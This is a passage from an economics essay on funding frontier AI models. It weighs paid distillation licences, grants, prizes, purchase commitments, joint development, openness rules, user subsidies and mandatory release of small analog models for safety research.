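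China has threatened to retaliate. In July its commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" after American officials raised the possibility of sanctions (AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026)). In September, after several American agencies issued a joint advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It promised "resolute countermeasures" without naming any. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which would hurt the American companies that build on them. Full American sanctions could also hurt those companies.

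### Charging for copies

A suggestion from October 2026 is that a pioneer could charge other firms to distil its model. If twenty firms want to do so, each could pay a twentieth of the model's development cost. For a $10 billion model, each would pay $0.5 billion, and the pioneer would recover the full $10 billion. A firm that would otherwise spend $2 billion catching up (k = 0.2) would save up to $1.5 billion.

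The pioneer also loses sales to the firms it has helped. With a six-month lead and one follower, it would have earned $12.6 billion before development costs, so selling copies is profitable only if the fees exceed the part of that profit it loses.

| Firms that pay $0.5 billion | Total fees | Share of its own profit the pioneer can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $10 billion | 79% |
| 10 | $5 billion | 40% |
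| 5 | $2.5 billion | 20% |

The losses would be largest if all twenty buyers sold the same product from the first day. If the whole market then yielded $0.6 billion a month, as it does when two firms compete, each of the 21 sellers would get about $0.5 billion over 18 months. The buyers would earn back only their fee, with nothing left for their own costs, and the pioneer's profit would fall from $2.6 billion to $0.5 billion. In practice, prices would probably drop further with so many sellers. The scheme makes more sense for buyers in other markets, such as a company that wants a model for its own factories or for a language the pioneer neglects.

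The other difficulty is that firms may refuse to pay. If only five firms pay and the pioneer still wants its full cost back, the fee rises to $2 billion, and following without permission costs no more than that. Distilling without permission is often cheaper still, because even 29 million exchanges with Claude would cost roughly $1 million to $12 million. Firms will pay hundreds of millions only if the developer's technical protections block unauthorised copying, or if the licence includes something that copiers can't get, such as the full reasoning. Under Anthropic's present rules, the Chinese laboratories couldn't buy a licence anyway.

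Some Chinese developers already charge some large commercial users for the right to use their open-weight models. The House committees report that new licences for these models require such users to negotiate separate agreements.

Paid copying could make a race worse, because the winner collects fees from everyone else. With twenty buyers, the fees widen the financial gap between first and second place by $10.5 billion, before subtracting lost sales. This added incentive to race disappears if the firms agree before the work starts on who will build the model and what each will pay.

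### Grants, prizes and promised purchases

Public money can get a model built without making it more profitable to go first than to follow. In the two-firm example with a three-month lead, the pioneer loses $1 billion and the follower makes $2.5 billion, so neither firm starts. A $1.5 billion grant to whichever firm goes first would turn its loss into a $0.5 billion profit. Each firm would still rather follow, so the government might have to wait for a volunteer or pay more. The grant wouldn't start a race unless it exceeded $3.5 billion.

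Actual programmes don't work like this. The European Union's AI Factories give companies and researchers access to publicly supported supercomputers, which lowers C for projects far smaller than a frontier model. In China, according to the House committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading developers survive heavy losses. This support lets followers keep selling at prices American competitors struggle to match, so it probably reduces what a pioneer earns from its lead. Governments can also race each other, as when the House committees' main answer to cheap Chinese models is to build an American alternative.

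A prize costs the sponsor nothing unless someone succeeds. The American defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair software faults. The winning team received $4 million in August 2025. DARPA also paid other teams, and the finalists released their systems as open source, which avoided some of the waste of a race with a single winner. But $4 million is only 0.4% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. A prize large enough to repay a frontier developer would strongly encourage developers to rush if only the first to finish could win it.

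Purchase commitments can reward followers as well as pioneers. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, with a bonus on early doses for any manufacturer that met the standard. Those vaccines were already close to ready, so the money mostly paid for factories.

Suppose a government made a similar promise to AI developers, worth $0.1 billion a month in profit to every firm that passed a safety standard. With a three-month lead, the pioneer would gain $1.8 billion over 18 months and the follower $1.5 billion over 15. This would turn the pioneer's $1 billion loss into a $0.8 billion profit, but increase the advantage of being first by only $0.3 billion. The American defence department's AI contracts of July 2025 were a weaker commitment, because they allowed spending of up to $200 million each on Anthropic,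 Google, OpenAI and xAI without promising it.

### Building a model together

If the two firms in the example developed the model jointly, each would pay $5 billion, sell for all 18 months and make $0.4 billion. Their combined $0.8 billion is less than the $1.5 billion they would make if one led by three months, because they would compete from the first day. But neither would agree to lead, so the joint project is better than nothing. It also removes the race between them, though not with other developers.

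The best-known precedent for sharing costs is Sematech, which fourteen American chip makers formed in 1987, with the government paying about half of the budget. The members shared research on manufacturing but still competed with their own chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that Sematech led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million, which suggests that it spared them some duplicated work.

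More than a thousand researchers built the open language model BLOOM together and released it in 2022. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, using computing time worth around €3 million. BLOOM shows that joint development is possible, but not that rivals would share a bill a thousand times larger. The leading companies cooperate mainly on safety, as in the White House Accord, which doesn't commit them to share any development costs. A joint project would also have to satisfy antitrust authorities, because firms that agree on what to build could easily agree to slow down as well. Gan found that laboratories slow down when they share findings immediately, which may help safety but could also reduce competition.

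### Openness and subsidies for users

Developers can also share what they know by releasing documentation, tools or downloadable weights that make a model easier for others to adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a developer would choose to do this. Its economic model has an incumbent developer, a deployer that builds a product on the incumbent's AI model, and an entrant that later offers a competing AI model.

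In the first period, the incumbent chooses a licence fee and a degree of openness, and the deployer decides how much to spend on adapting the model. More openness and more use both make later adaptation cheaper. The deployer's experience reduces the cost of adapting only the incumbent's model, while what the incumbent publishes also reduces the cost of adapting the entrant's model if the deployer switches in the second period.

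| Effect of experience | Incumbent's strategy | Fee | Openness | Deployer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Harvest | High | Full | Switches |
| Stronger | Defend | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Strongest | Dominate | Low | Greater, but partial | Stays |

Under Harvest, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer as a customer and earns what it can before then. Under Defend, it withholds information to make switching harder. Under Dominate, it charges little at first so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains too much experience with it to leave.

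A law requiring full openness can backfire under Dominate, where the incumbent charges a low fee to keep the deployer. With the law in place, the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it goes back to Harvest and charges a higher fee. That fee can reduce adaptation in the first period even though adapting has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss from reduced adaptation exceeds the second-period gain from easier switching. If the loss is $15 million and the gain is $8 million, for example, the law leaves society $7 million worse off. The trap can disappear if the deployer can take its experience to another model, because the incumbent then struggles to keep customers even without the law.

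A small subsidy for each use of a model can help all three firms at taxpayers' expense. The deployer uses the model more, so charging high fees now becomes worth more to the incumbent than keeping the customer later. An incumbent that was close to giving up Defend switches to Harvest and stops restricting information. It earns more now, the entrant wins the deployer later, and the deployer and its users benefit from cheaper adaptation.

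The same subsidy can do harm when the incumbent would otherwise choose Dominate. The incumbent may respond by switching to Defend, raising its fee by more than the subsidy and publishing less. The deployer then pays more per use, net of the subsidy, and society is worse off even before counting what the government spent.

Xu and colleagues study a model that already exists, hold its quality fixed and leave out C, so their results can't show whether a subsidy would persuade anyone to pay to develop a better one. Their work is most useful as a warning to governments that want to help pioneers by subsidizing their customers, because a developer will change its prices and openness in response.

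### Releasing small research models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring frontier developers to release a small "analog" of each leading model. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters, use the same training data, and learn from the large model through distillation. The developer would publish the weights within one to three months of the large model's release, under a licence that lets anyone use them. Outside researchers could then test safety methods on the small model, and the developer could apply those that work to the large one.

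The best evidence for this comes from experiments with steering vectors, adjustments to a model's internal activity that change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers used a half-billion-parameter model to find a vector that suppressed a hidden harmful response. After they translated it for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the response appeared less than 5 percent of the time, down from nearly 100 percent. Another group moved vectors from models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 350 times larger than that 8-billion-parameter model, and some dangerous abilities may not appear in small models.

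Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000, which seems far too low if it must use the large model's training data. They allow 5,700 chip-hours for the main training, but Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, took 1.26 million, which would cost about $2.5 million at $2 an hour. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the proposed minimum is also higher, at 14 billion parameters, and an analog at the 5 percent limit would cost roughly $44 million on the same data. That is still less than half a percent of a $10 billion development bill.

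The developer could lose much more through what the analog reveals. The analog's weights would contain some of what the large model had learned, and the developer would have to publish its training scripts or equivalent documentation. Followers would legally get, at the pioneer's expense, part of what Anthropic is trying to stop distillers from taking. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that developers could keep their most valuable methods secret and that the analog would be too weak to replace the original. That is more convincing at 0.5 percent than at 5 percent. A delay of one to three months is also short compared with measured leads of about two to seven months.

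Another objection concerns safety. According to the House committees, anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars of computing. The proposal includes a security check before release, but if the check misses something, a developer can't withdraw the weights afterward.

An analog helps outside researchers but doesn't repay the developer. A government that wanted to do both could cover the cost of $2.5 million to $44 million, start with the smallest useful analog, and test whether safety methods transfer to frontier models before requiring any release.
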